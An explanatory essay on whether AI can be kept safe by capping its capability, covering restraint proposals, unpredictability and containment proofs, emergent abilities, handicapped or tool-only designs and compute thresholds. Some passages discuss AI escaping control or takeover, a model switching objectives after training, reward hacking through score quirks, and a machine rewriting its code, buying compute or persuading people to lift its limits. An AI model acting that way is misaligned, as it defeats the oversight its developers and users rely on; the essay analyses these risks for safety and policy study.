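# Can AI be made safe by keeping it less capable than people?

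## The proposal to keep machines weak, and the argument against it

Capability restraint is the policy of delaying artificial intelligence (AI) systems above some level of ability, or not building them at all. Its proponents fear that people will lose control of machines that out-think them. The AI industry has mostly preferred to address the same fear by building the machines and engineering them to stay under human direction.

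In *Close the Gates*, the physicist Aguirre (2024) stated the proposal plainly: "don't build machines smarter than us". He guessed that most people would find this sane, but observed that few AI researchers held this position because they tend to take the technology's advance as given.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed a version of this idea. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. They argued that a system vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it faithfully pursued what its makers intended. The limits would rise as confidence in safety methods grows and as people themselves become more capable, and developers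 would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. In an accompanying post, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, and "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

Three and a half years earlier, the same company had given two reasons for building superintelligence. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever said they expected it to make the world much better. They also thought it would be very hard to stop, because the benefits were so large, the cost of building it fell every year and a growing number of groups were working on it. Stopping it, they wrote, "would require something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

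The 2026 statement does not reverse the 2023 one, which already suggested that developers might agree to cap the yearly growth in capability at the frontier, and that an international authority should inspect any project above a certain size. The 2023 statement rejected a permanent stop. In 2026 Altman and Brockman still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so their limit concerns how far above people a machine may go, whereas Aguirre wants to stop at roughly the human level. The new elements are that they measure the limit against human ability, and that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future by building it. They do not return to the surveillance argument. They ask every leading developer to make the same commitment, but do not say what should happen if one refuses.

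### Terms

The systems at issue are general-purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey written by over 100 independent experts, describes them as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many different tasks, from summarising text to writing computer code. In the learning stage, called training, a developer runs data through a large network of adjustable numbers and gradually changes the numbers so that the network's predictions improve. Those numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. The trained weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. If a model is open-weight, anybody may download, run and alter its weights.

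Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Aguirre cites an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and reckons that the largest training runs had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years. Compute comes up constantly in discussions of restraint because more of it has reliably made models better at the prediction task they train on, and because it requires chips, electricity and money that outsiders might be able to track. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

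A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, so the models that qualify change. Aguirre drew his line somewhat past the frontier of September 2024, when GPT-4 was still his main example. By February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* was listing GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro among current systems. The report also describes capabilities as "jagged", because leading systems answer graduate-level science questions as well as experts do but still miscount the objects in a picture. There is therefore no single point at which a machine becomes "smarter than people", and anyone who wants a ceiling (a stated level that developers undertake not to pass) has to say what it measures.

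*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks, use tools and interact with its environment with relatively little human intervention. Agents make the control problem more pressing because a person may see a bad action only after the agent has taken it. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It is one part of engineered control, which includes any design, training or checking method meant to keep a highly capable system under human direction.

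### Three scales of restraint

"Keep AI weak" can mean a limit on one system, a limit one developer sets for itself, or a limit on everyone. An objection that defeats one of these proposals may not apply to the others, and much of the debate fails to keep them separate.

Limiting a single system is an engineering problem. Aguirre would cap the computation used to train any individual network and the speed at which it runs. The success of these caps depends on whether the machine is as weak as its makers think and whether somebody can later make it stronger with better tools or more training, but not on what rivals do.

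A developer that limits itself still faces the technical problem, and now has a commercial one too. OpenAI limited itself in September 2026, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". Because such a limit is unilateral, a company can adopt it overnight, but it doesn't bind anyone else.

A limit on everyone requires agreement among governments or developers, and a way to verify that each party complies without having to trust it. Aguirre's "hard limit" on training computation and the inspecting authority that OpenAI proposed in 2023 are both proposals of this kind. The surveillance objection applies only at this scale, because a company that declines to build something has no need to watch anybody. A worldwide limit still faces the engineering problem that no one, including an inspector, may be able to tell how capable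 a given system is.

### Early statements

The fear that machines will take control is about as old as the field of AI. In a passage from the early 1950s that Aguirre quotes, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machine thinking, once begun, would soon outstrip human powers. Machines would not die, he wrote, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", but he did not propose a policy in the passage.

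In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can produce things that people did not put into it. His evidence was a checkers (draughts) program that adjusted its strategy from the record of past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He warned that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers".

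Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand anything a machine does, but he worried that they might understand it too late, after the machine had finished. He thought this could happen "even when machines do not in any way transcend man's intelligence", and compared it to driving a car so fast that it hits the wall before the driver can react. If he was right, a machine that is less intelligent than its operators but much faster can still escape their control, and keeping machines less intelligent than people would remove only part of the danger. Wiener's own remedy was that human understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance. The 2026 proposal to let limits rise as human capabilities grow looks much like this.

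He also doubted that a servant could be both perfectly obedient and perfectly intelligent, since "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He based this early doubt about engineered control on an analogy with slavery rather than on an experiment.

The first widely read call to hold back came in 2000 from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Wired* magazine, he argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that copy themselves, and that no shield against them would work in time. He argued that the realistic course was "relinquishment", deciding not to develop technologies that are too dangerous, and cited the renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent.

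The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered Joy within months, and his answer already contains much of the later case against restraint. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed that the dangers were real and the technologies feasible, but objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that doing so would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations" and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have it to themselves. It would also mean telling cancer patients that their treatments were cancelled. He did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He described the disagreement as being over how broad an area of technology one can sensibly give up.

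Kurzweil's alternative in 2000 was to carry on, with regulation, technical defences and "computer-assisted surveillance" by law enforcement. OpenAI in 2023 expected stopping to involve surveillance too, so anyone who objects to restraint on that ground has to compare how much surveillance each course would involve.

### The argument in six steps

Aguirre's more recent case for restraint is fuller than Joy's. He argues that systems able to match or beat human experts may be only a few years away, and that they would disrupt societies faster than anyone could manage. Such systems could also do AI research and help build more capable successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He expects this to lead almost inevitably to intelligences that nobody controls. He considers restraint a modest sacrifice because he thinks systems below his proposed limit can deliver nearly all the benefits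 people want. Whatever truly requires a superhuman machine can, in his view, wait until humanity chooses, carefully and together, to build one. He also points out that people have turned away from feasible technologies before, including human cloning.

Aguirre's claim that weaker systems could supply the cures and the growth matters more than its place in the list suggests. If he is wrong, keeping machines weak would mean giving up those benefits, and Kurzweil's argument about cancer patients would apply again. Aguirre was judging machines that did not exist when he made the claim, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it before they are built.

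The reply to all this usually grants the danger and denies that restraint can last. Spelled out, it goes:

1. Nobody can predict what a superhuman system will do.
2. So it is safer not to build one.
3. Restraint works only if everyone able to build one holds back for as long as the danger lasts.
4. Competition rewards whoever breaks ranks.
5. Diffusion, the spread of methods, trained models and know-how from the first developers to others, keeps adding to the number of those able to build.
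6. So restraint fails, and only engineered control is left.

Step 1 is a reason for restraint, even though people who use this argument against restraint often begin with it. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) gives the strongest form of step 1 in *Unpredictability of AI*, claiming to prove that people cannot consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even when they know its goals. Step 2 also requires the premise that the unpredicted actions could do grave harm. Someone who accepts both claims has a reason to hold back and, so far, no reason to think that holding back is futile.

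The case against the proposal rests on steps 4 and 5. Kurzweil's phrase "economic suicide" summarizes step 4. OpenAI's 2023 remarks about falling costs and a growing number of builders make the point in step 5, which is especially clear for open-weight models. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that once a model's weights are public, its risks spread irreversibly and across borders.

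Both steps matter because the wording of step 3 is so demanding, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose that each party able to build a superhuman system has a 99% chance of holding back in any given year, independently of the others. With *n* such parties and a danger that lasts *T* years, the chance that nobody builds one is 0.99 raised to the power *n* × *T*. That is about 60% for five parties over ten years, and below 1% for fifty parties over the same period. Competition lowers the 99% and diffusion raises *n*, so their effects compound. The figures are invented, and the result depends a good deal on the assumption of independence, which an agreement with inspections is meant to change by making each party's choice depend on what the others do.

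Step 6 also assumes, without support from steps 1 to 5, that restraint and engineered control exclude each other, so that if one fails, only the other is left. In the toy calculation, *T* is the time until superhuman systems stop being dangerous to build, and progress on engineered control is one of the things that would shorten it. A delay of a few years would not work as a permanent barrier, but it might greatly help the people working on control. Altman and Brockman's limits combine the two approaches, since they loosen as safety methods improve.

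The failure of restraint does not show that engineered control will succeed. Step 6 only leaves it as the remaining option. Step 1 is also a problem for those who favor engineered control, because engineers would have to control a system without being able to predict what it will do. Yampolskiy himself concludes that completely safe AI is impossible, but that safer AI is still worth working for because people can predict some things about the systems they design.

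## What cannot be predicted about a system smarter than people

Step 1 of the argument, that nobody can predict what a superhuman system will do, can mean two things. It can mean that nobody can predict which actions a given system will take (unpredictable behaviour), or what a system will be able to do once its developers have trained it (unpredictable capability). Either can occur without the other. The programmers of a chess engine may have measured its strength over thousands of games and still not know its next move. Someone about to train a new engine may not know how strong it will be.

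### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy's short proof works by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The supposition is strong, so refuting it establishes rather little. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and someone who foresaw 999 decisions in every 1,000 would still fall short of that. The proof doesn't establish how many decisions must be unpredictable, or how much those decisions would matter. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and that people can typically foresee the overall behaviour of an intelligent system without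 knowing its intermediate steps. He also quotes writers who thought much more was predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected economic rationality to make some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences foreseeable, and thought their makers' values would help predict the world they produced. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested starting with whatever the laws of physics exclude.

It is also doubtful that anyone who can predict a decision must be able to make it. A developer can run a second copy of a program on the same input, with any randomness fixed, and read the decision off the copy before the original acts. The developer has predicted the decision without becoming any smarter. Yampolskiy might not count this as prediction, since he cites Stephen Wolfram's principle that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them. But much safety testing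 consists of running the system and watching what it does. The weakness of such testing is that it has to include the situations the system will later meet, and nobody can list those for a system that acts in the open world.

The proof also leaves out time. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, separated "weak superhumanity", a mind like a person's that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which involves more than speed. He doubted that a dog's mind would arrive at any human insight, even if it ran very fast and lived through a thousand years. With enough time, a person could in principle work out each decision of a merely fast mind, because a person could reach the same decision. But the answer would come too late to be useful, which was Wiener's worry about machines no more intelligent than their operators.

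A person also doesn't have to predict an answer to judge it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand can mean trying up to 24 primes, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes a single multiplication. For suitably chosen numbers many hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a way for ordinary computers to find the factors in a reasonable time, though they can check a proposed answer almost instantly. Someone who asks a superhuman machine for the factors can't predict the digits, but can reject any answer that fails the multiplication, and so knows in advance that no wrong answer will be accepted. The check limits the machine's behaviour even though the person can't do what the machine does. Proposals to have weaker systems oversee stronger ones also depend on answers being easier to check than to find.

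For some tasks there may be no such gap. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, the AI-risk researcher Yudkowsky (2015) imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. That person would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but would not recognise the sketch as a solution, because they lack the facts that explain why it works. They could build it to find out, but people want to avoid testing a plan that way when it might be dangerous.

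The last line of the proof assumes that smartness is a single quantity, so that anyone who matches a system's decisions must match its intelligence. This is false in a small enough domain. Anyone who knows the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe can play it perfectly, as Yudkowsky notes, so even a perfect opponent can only draw. He also points out that a system less competent than people overall can still be unpredictable, because it may search for solutions in places that people find hard to explore. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things can be read this way. Keeping machines from exceeding the human level would therefore not make them predictable, though it might limit the damage their unexpected actions could do.

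### Predicting the result without the moves

Vinge came to the problem as a fiction writer. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work, opens with his recollection of trying to write a story about a person with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." By 1993 Vinge was saying that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future." He claimed that once greater-than-human minds drive events, the old ways of extrapolating the course of history stop working.

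The Arbital entry makes a narrower claim that partly contradicts his. As a program becomes more intelligent, people grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If its programmers could have predicted its every move, they could have played just as well themselves. To build a superhuman player, they had to give up the ability to predict its exact moves, but they still knew it would try to win.

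The rating system that chess players use puts numbers on this. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

For a difference of 800 rating points, the power of ten is 10⁻², so E = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Suppose a spectator has a 50% chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves. Over a game of 40 moves, the chance of guessing them all is 1 in 2⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. The spectator can still expect the stronger player to take about 99 of every 100 points.

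Arbital uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to show where this confidence comes from. Before each move, the spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The spectator makes the same forecast for either player's next move but a very different one for the game, because RandomBlue will sometimes pick a blunder. If Deep Blue makes a move that the spectator thought unlikely, it has probably found something the spectator missed, and its opponent's chances have got worse. But if RandomBlue makes the same move, its opponent's chances have improved. So the spectator's confidence in Deep Blue rests on a belief about its aim and skill, and could not have come from the move-by-move probabilities alone.

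Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by how far an observation shifts the observer's beliefs, and proposes as a rule of thumb that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence. In chess, a wider gap in ability makes the stronger player's moves more surprising but the result less so. The 0.99 figure depends on a long record of games played under fixed rules. No such record exists for superhuman systems acting in the world, so the figure illustrates the reasoning and is not an estimate about AI.

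### If nobody knows the goal

Yudkowsky gives an everyday version in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. A friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. He needs to know only that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

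A superhuman system will reliably reach its goal even when people are wrong about what that goal is. If people know the goal and it is good, the system's unpredictable moves may be harmless, or even the reason for having it, since they are how it does better than a person would. If people do not know the goal, they can still predict that the system will get what it seeks, but anyone who wants to stop it cannot count on foreseeing its moves.

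Knowing the goal is enough only if the goal covers everything that people care about. A bad chess move hurts nobody, but Yampolskiy observes that in the world there are endless paths to any desirable state, and the great majority are unsafe. The goals that developers specify also tend to be stand-ins for what they want. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game-playing program that is rewarded for its score because its designers want it to finish the game. The program may find that it can score far more by exploiting some quirk and never finishing. The paper also discusses the possibility that a large model does what its developers intend during training and then switches to another objective in use. Deep Blue's programmers wrote down the criterion it used to choose moves, whereas developers of language models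 train them until the behaviour looks right and have to infer from that behaviour what goal, if any, a model has acquired.

The claim that the system gets what it seeks may also be too strong. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that chaos limits any intelligence. Neither people nor an arbitrarily intelligent machine could predict the weather more than about ten days ahead. People can still partly control the weather by seeding clouds, so chaos limits control less than it limits prediction. But markets and wars involve plenty of chance, while chess involves none, so a gap in skill that almost guarantees a win at chess might matter much less elsewhere. How much less greatly affects how dangerous a superhuman system with the wrong goal would be.

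### Whether anyone could prove a system safe

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that it is also impossible in general to prove that a system will do no harm, even without foreseeing its particular actions. Their argument is that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people. They derive this from the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if, like this one, no procedure solves every case.

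Suppose that a perfect harm-checker exists. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation so that this part cannot hurt anyone, and then carries out a definite harmful act. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would also determine whether T stops. Because this works for any T and I, the harm-checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect harm-checker exists.

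This is a result about all programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Containing the machine completely would then require judging arbitrary programs, which nobody can do in every case.

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk accept the theorem but dispute the conclusions people drew from it. They point out that a program which prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable, just as Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers deal with particular programs, which they can write to be easier to check. The researchers also dispute the added assumption, arguing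 that developers could in principle build even a superhuman system so that it does not run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. The researchers admit that a program which is checkable in principle can still be so complicated that its consequences surprise everyone.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, already works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They think the restriction would make a superintelligence useless for the purposes people have in mind, such as dealing with epidemics and climate change, because those require powerful sensors and the whole world as input. The disagreement is then about whether a system narrow enough to check would still be worth having, rather than about computability, and no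 theorem settles that. In their 2016 draft they also concede that people run billions of programs and are reasonably confident, without proof, that a phone app won't set off a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

They conclude that in the best case a checker would have to tolerate some small rate of error. They do not discuss that its designers could choose which errors it makes. A checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof of harmlessness never approves a harmful program, provided that its definition of harm is right. Its only errors are refusals of harmless programs. The theorem allows for a checker like this. But if it refused every powerful system anyone proposed, relying on it would amount to capability restraint.

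Melo and colleagues sketch how developers might build a system that passes. The developers would start from a finite set of components with proven properties and combine them only by operations that preserve those properties. This yields an infinite family of systems that keep the guarantee. For example, a standard feed-forward network, in which data passes through a fixed series of layers, always finishes after a fixed amount of computation. Its designers can therefore send every output to a judge, a program that approves or rejects it, and replace any rejected output with a harmless default, so the combined system never produces an output that the judge would reject.

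The main difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people value. The guarantee also fails when the network runs in a loop until it meets a stopping condition, which is roughly how an agent works. The loop may never end, and the judge has approved only individual outputs, not their combined effect. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the system to stop after a limited number of steps, using either a counter or a penalty for continuing, and they accept that the penalty would reduce what the system can do. Developers do not build today's frontier models from proven parts, so for now the proposal shows only that the impossibility theorem does not rule out safe designs.

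Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that people may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived, which matters for any ceiling on capability. They rely on a more general theorem by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice, under which no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a property such as superintelligence. The Cambridge reply applies again, because developers can test a particular machine, though only after they have trained it.

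### Unpredictable capability

Before training a model, developers can forecast its average error at predicting text, because this error, measured as perplexity, falls smoothly as training compute grows. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described accurately forecasting the model's final error from training runs that used a thousandth of its compute or less. But a forecast of perplexity does not show which tasks a model will be able to do, and a capability ceiling is meant to control that.

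In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, then at Google, and colleagues argued that some skills do not follow the smooth curve. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then their scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The scores of Google's LaMDA jumped at about 10²³ FLOP.

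In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the tests. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols it got wrong, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement.

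A model that improves steadily can appear to improve suddenly if people look only at whether its complete answers are right. Suppose an answer is ten symbols long and the model gets each symbol right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that chance goes from 0.1% to about 3% to 35%, and at *p* = 0.99 it is 90%.

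This makes the leap less mysterious but does not make it harmless. Many dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing. A cyberattack that needs ten correct steps, for example, fails if one is wrong. A forecaster who tracked *p* could have seen the danger coming, but only if they had known in advance which task to measure and how to give partial credit for it.

Later work has not clearly supported either side. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models performed at chance level until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. In the same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning, which is extra training on a particular task, made the jump appear in smaller models. They used this to forecast whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Schaeffer and different co-authors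 later studied why specific abilities remained hard to forecast. They found that predicting scores on multiple-choice tests also requires predicting how much probability a model will give to each wrong answer, which does not follow from its average error.

In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined existing data on forecasts of this kind and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Apparently minor changes to an experiment could completely alter the pattern. Also in 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models that differed only in their random starting point. Some models acquired a skill while others of the same size did not, though the odds of acquiring it changed gradually with scale. If frontier models behave the same way, two training runs with identical compute could end up on different sides of a capability threshold that matters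 to a regulator. Repeating a frontier run dozens of times to find out would be too expensive for any developer.

### Where a ceiling would have to go

Unpredictable behaviour is a reason to limit a system's capability mainly when people are unsure of its goal. It is a weaker reason for tasks where people can easily check the output, and it would be weaker still if developers learned to build capable systems from proven parts.

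Unpredictable capability makes it hard to say where restraint should begin. If developers agree on a ceiling in terms of training compute or perplexity, they fix something close to an average, but individual skills can still vary. If the task in the toy model above took fifty steps instead of ten, raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 would increase the chance of success from 0.5% to about 61%. A ceiling at 0.9 would look safe, but a modest improvement beyond it would produce a system that usually succeeds.

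Developers could set the ceiling far below any level that worries them, but they would give up more of the benefits. They could also raise capability toward the ceiling in small steps and test after each one. Snell and colleagues forecast the skills of models trained with up to four times as much compute. If the largest training runs grew a hundred-million-fold in ten years, as Aguirre estimates, they grew about sixfold a year, and a fourfold increase took roughly nine months. At that pace, even if the method worked as well on frontier models, it would give less than a year's warning, and only of skills that somebody had thought to test for.

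## Ways to limit how capable a system is, and where each fails

If developers cannot forecast which skills a training run will produce, they could still train a general system and then limit its abilities. They could also leave out some property that a dangerous system would need, or stop the training early. Advocates have worked out each of these options in some detail.

### Handicapping a general system

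In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose building human limits into the machine. They call a system artificially stupid at a task if its designers deliberately restrict it to match what a person can do. Designers first did this to make programs convincing or pleasant. Programmers add typing errors to chatbots that compete to pass for human, and video-game designers make enemies miss their first shot so the player can see where the attack is coming from. Trazzi and Yampolskiy want to do the same to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. They do not expect such a machine to stop at the human level by itself, since Go programs went from strong amateur to superhuman within months.

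Most of Trazzi and Yampolskiy's restrictions apply to hardware. The machine would perform no more operations per second than a brain, for which they cite an upper estimate of 10¹⁷. They consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because the machine could then keep an offline copy of Wikipedia. They would prefer far less, and cite Turing's figure of 10⁷ bits, a little over a megabyte, as a practical capacity for a machine that imitates a person in conversation. Since people can hold only about seven items in mind, the machine's working memory would hold two or three pointers to items in long-term storage. They would also slow its decisions to follow Hick's law, the psychological finding that the time people take to choose grows in proportion to the information in the choice. Choosing among eight equally likely options involves three bits of information and choosing between two involves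 one, so the machine would take about three times as long to choose among eight.

Modern systems show how hard it is to pick these numbers. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter it would fill 1.5 gigabytes, over a thousand times Turing's figure, and it could do little more than write passable paragraphs. But a 10-gigabyte limit would allow a model of 8 billion parameters, and open-weight models of that size can hold a conversation and write working code. The cap on processing is looser still. A single H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, so the limit would allow about a hundred of them. Trazzi and Yampolskiy note that evolution did not necessarily make the brain an efficient computer, so a machine could perform fewer operations than a brain and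 still out-think it.

A slow machine can still be clever. Bostrom distinguished faster minds from better ones, much as Vinge did, and added a third category, a large collection of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system. Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that a machine with limited hardware might run at human speed and still think far better than a person. The collection of lesser minds is probably the bigger gap today, because Trazzi and Yampolskiy's limits apply to one machine at a time. An owner could run ten thousand copies, each within its cap, and divide a project among them.

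Trazzi and Yampolskiy add restrictions in software to close some of these gaps, including fourteen human biases that might make the machine safer. In their view, the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their plans will take, would keep the machine from successfully planning a takeover. Functional fixedness would stop it from using objects in ways nobody intended. The spotlight effect, which makes people overestimate how many others are watching them, would lead it to behave the same however closely it was supervised. This seems optimistic, because people with the planning fallacy have organised successful coups, and a bias towards keeping one's initial values preserves bad values as firmly as good ones. Bad planning would presumably also make the machine worse at useful work, such as drawing up hospital rotas. Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that some of the biases can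 lead to irrational behaviour and that designers should use them with caution.

Either the machine or a person could remove these restrictions. The machine could buy computing power online or rewrite its own code, so Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose writing a prohibition into the code, or encrypting the code to make changes harder. The machine might also persuade a person to change it. Trazzi and Yampolskiy dismissed this risk because they thought a machine of at most human intelligence would not be persuasive enough, but people of ordinary intelligence often persuade others to reveal their passwords. If the software works better with more memory, the owner has a reason to add memory without any persuasion from the machine, and anyone else with a copy can do the same.

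Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge several of the main criticisms of their design. It assumes that the first AGI will consist of neural networks that emulate the brain. Preventing self-improvement might be very difficult, and might even conflict with letting operators correct the machine. It may be impossible to build a generally intelligent system under such heavy constraints, and the method offers no route to a safe superintelligence. They also argue that a complete specification of human limits is at least as hard to produce as a machine that can pass for human in any conversation. Anyone who had the specification would know which questions a person can answer in a given time and what the answers would look like, and could use that knowledge to build such a machine. Designers therefore have to use rough limits. Even if those worked, customers would give up speed and memory, which are the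 main reasons for using a computer.

### Building tools instead of agents

Aguirre would keep the speed and the memory but have developers avoid systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from having all three together. Plenty of useful systems lack at least one. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person but does nothing else. A self-driving car acts without moment-to-moment instructions, but only on roads. The first version of ChatGPT could discuss almost anything, but responded only when somebody typed. Aguirre would have developers build tools like these, which people direct.

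Developers can easily leave autonomy out of a general model, but other people can add it back about as easily. A programmer writes a short program, called a harness, that sends the model a goal and a list of commands it may use, such as searching the web or running code. The model replies with a command. The harness carries it out, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back with a request for the next step. This repeats until the model replies that the task is complete. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, an independent developer published such a program, AutoGPT. It often got stuck in loops, mainly because the model made mistakes over long tasks, so a better model in the same harness gets further.

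The AI researcher Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, gives a model knowledge. Later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness, the software around the model, lets the model apply it. On this account, the expensive training stages supply generality and much of the intelligence, while a good part of the autonomy comes from ordinary software that a competent programmer can write. If a company tries to limit a general model by selling it as a tool, its customers can therefore add autonomy more easily than any other part of the system.

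Customers have good reason to add autonomy. Suppose an office task takes 200 steps and a person needs one minute to read and approve each step the tool suggests. Approvals take over three hours, perhaps longer than doing the task by hand. If an agent does all 200 steps alone and the person checks the result for ten minutes, the human time falls by a factor of 20. The essayist Gwern Branwen made this economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He also argued that agents will tend to be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to collect and which calculations are worth running. If he is right, developers who leave out autonomy also make their systems somewhat less intelligent.

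Leaving out generality is a more reliable limit. AlphaFold learned from data about proteins, and no harness will enable it to write a fraudulent email. Somebody who wanted a general agent would have to train a general model, which costs far more than writing a harness. But general models already exist, and one that can call AlphaFold effectively has AlphaFold's skill as well as its own. Relying on narrow tools therefore works only if developers also restrict the general models that could combine them, and those are the products that most people use. Aguirre proposes legal remedies, such as strict liability for developers whose systems combine all three properties, which would make such systems more expensive but no harder to build. Other researchers hope to design general systems that make predictions but don't act.

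### A ceiling on training compute

With a ceiling on training, developers never produce the more capable model, so its owner has no hidden ability to unlock. The ceiling needs a yardstick, and governments have so far mostly used training compute, because a developer can work it out before spending any money. For the networks behind today's language models, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

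where a token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. An outsider who knows how many chips a data centre has, and how long they ran, can make an independent estimate.

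The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Both thresholds trigger duties such as testing and reporting, but they don't limit how large a model a developer may train. In 2025, Aguirre proposed a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP.

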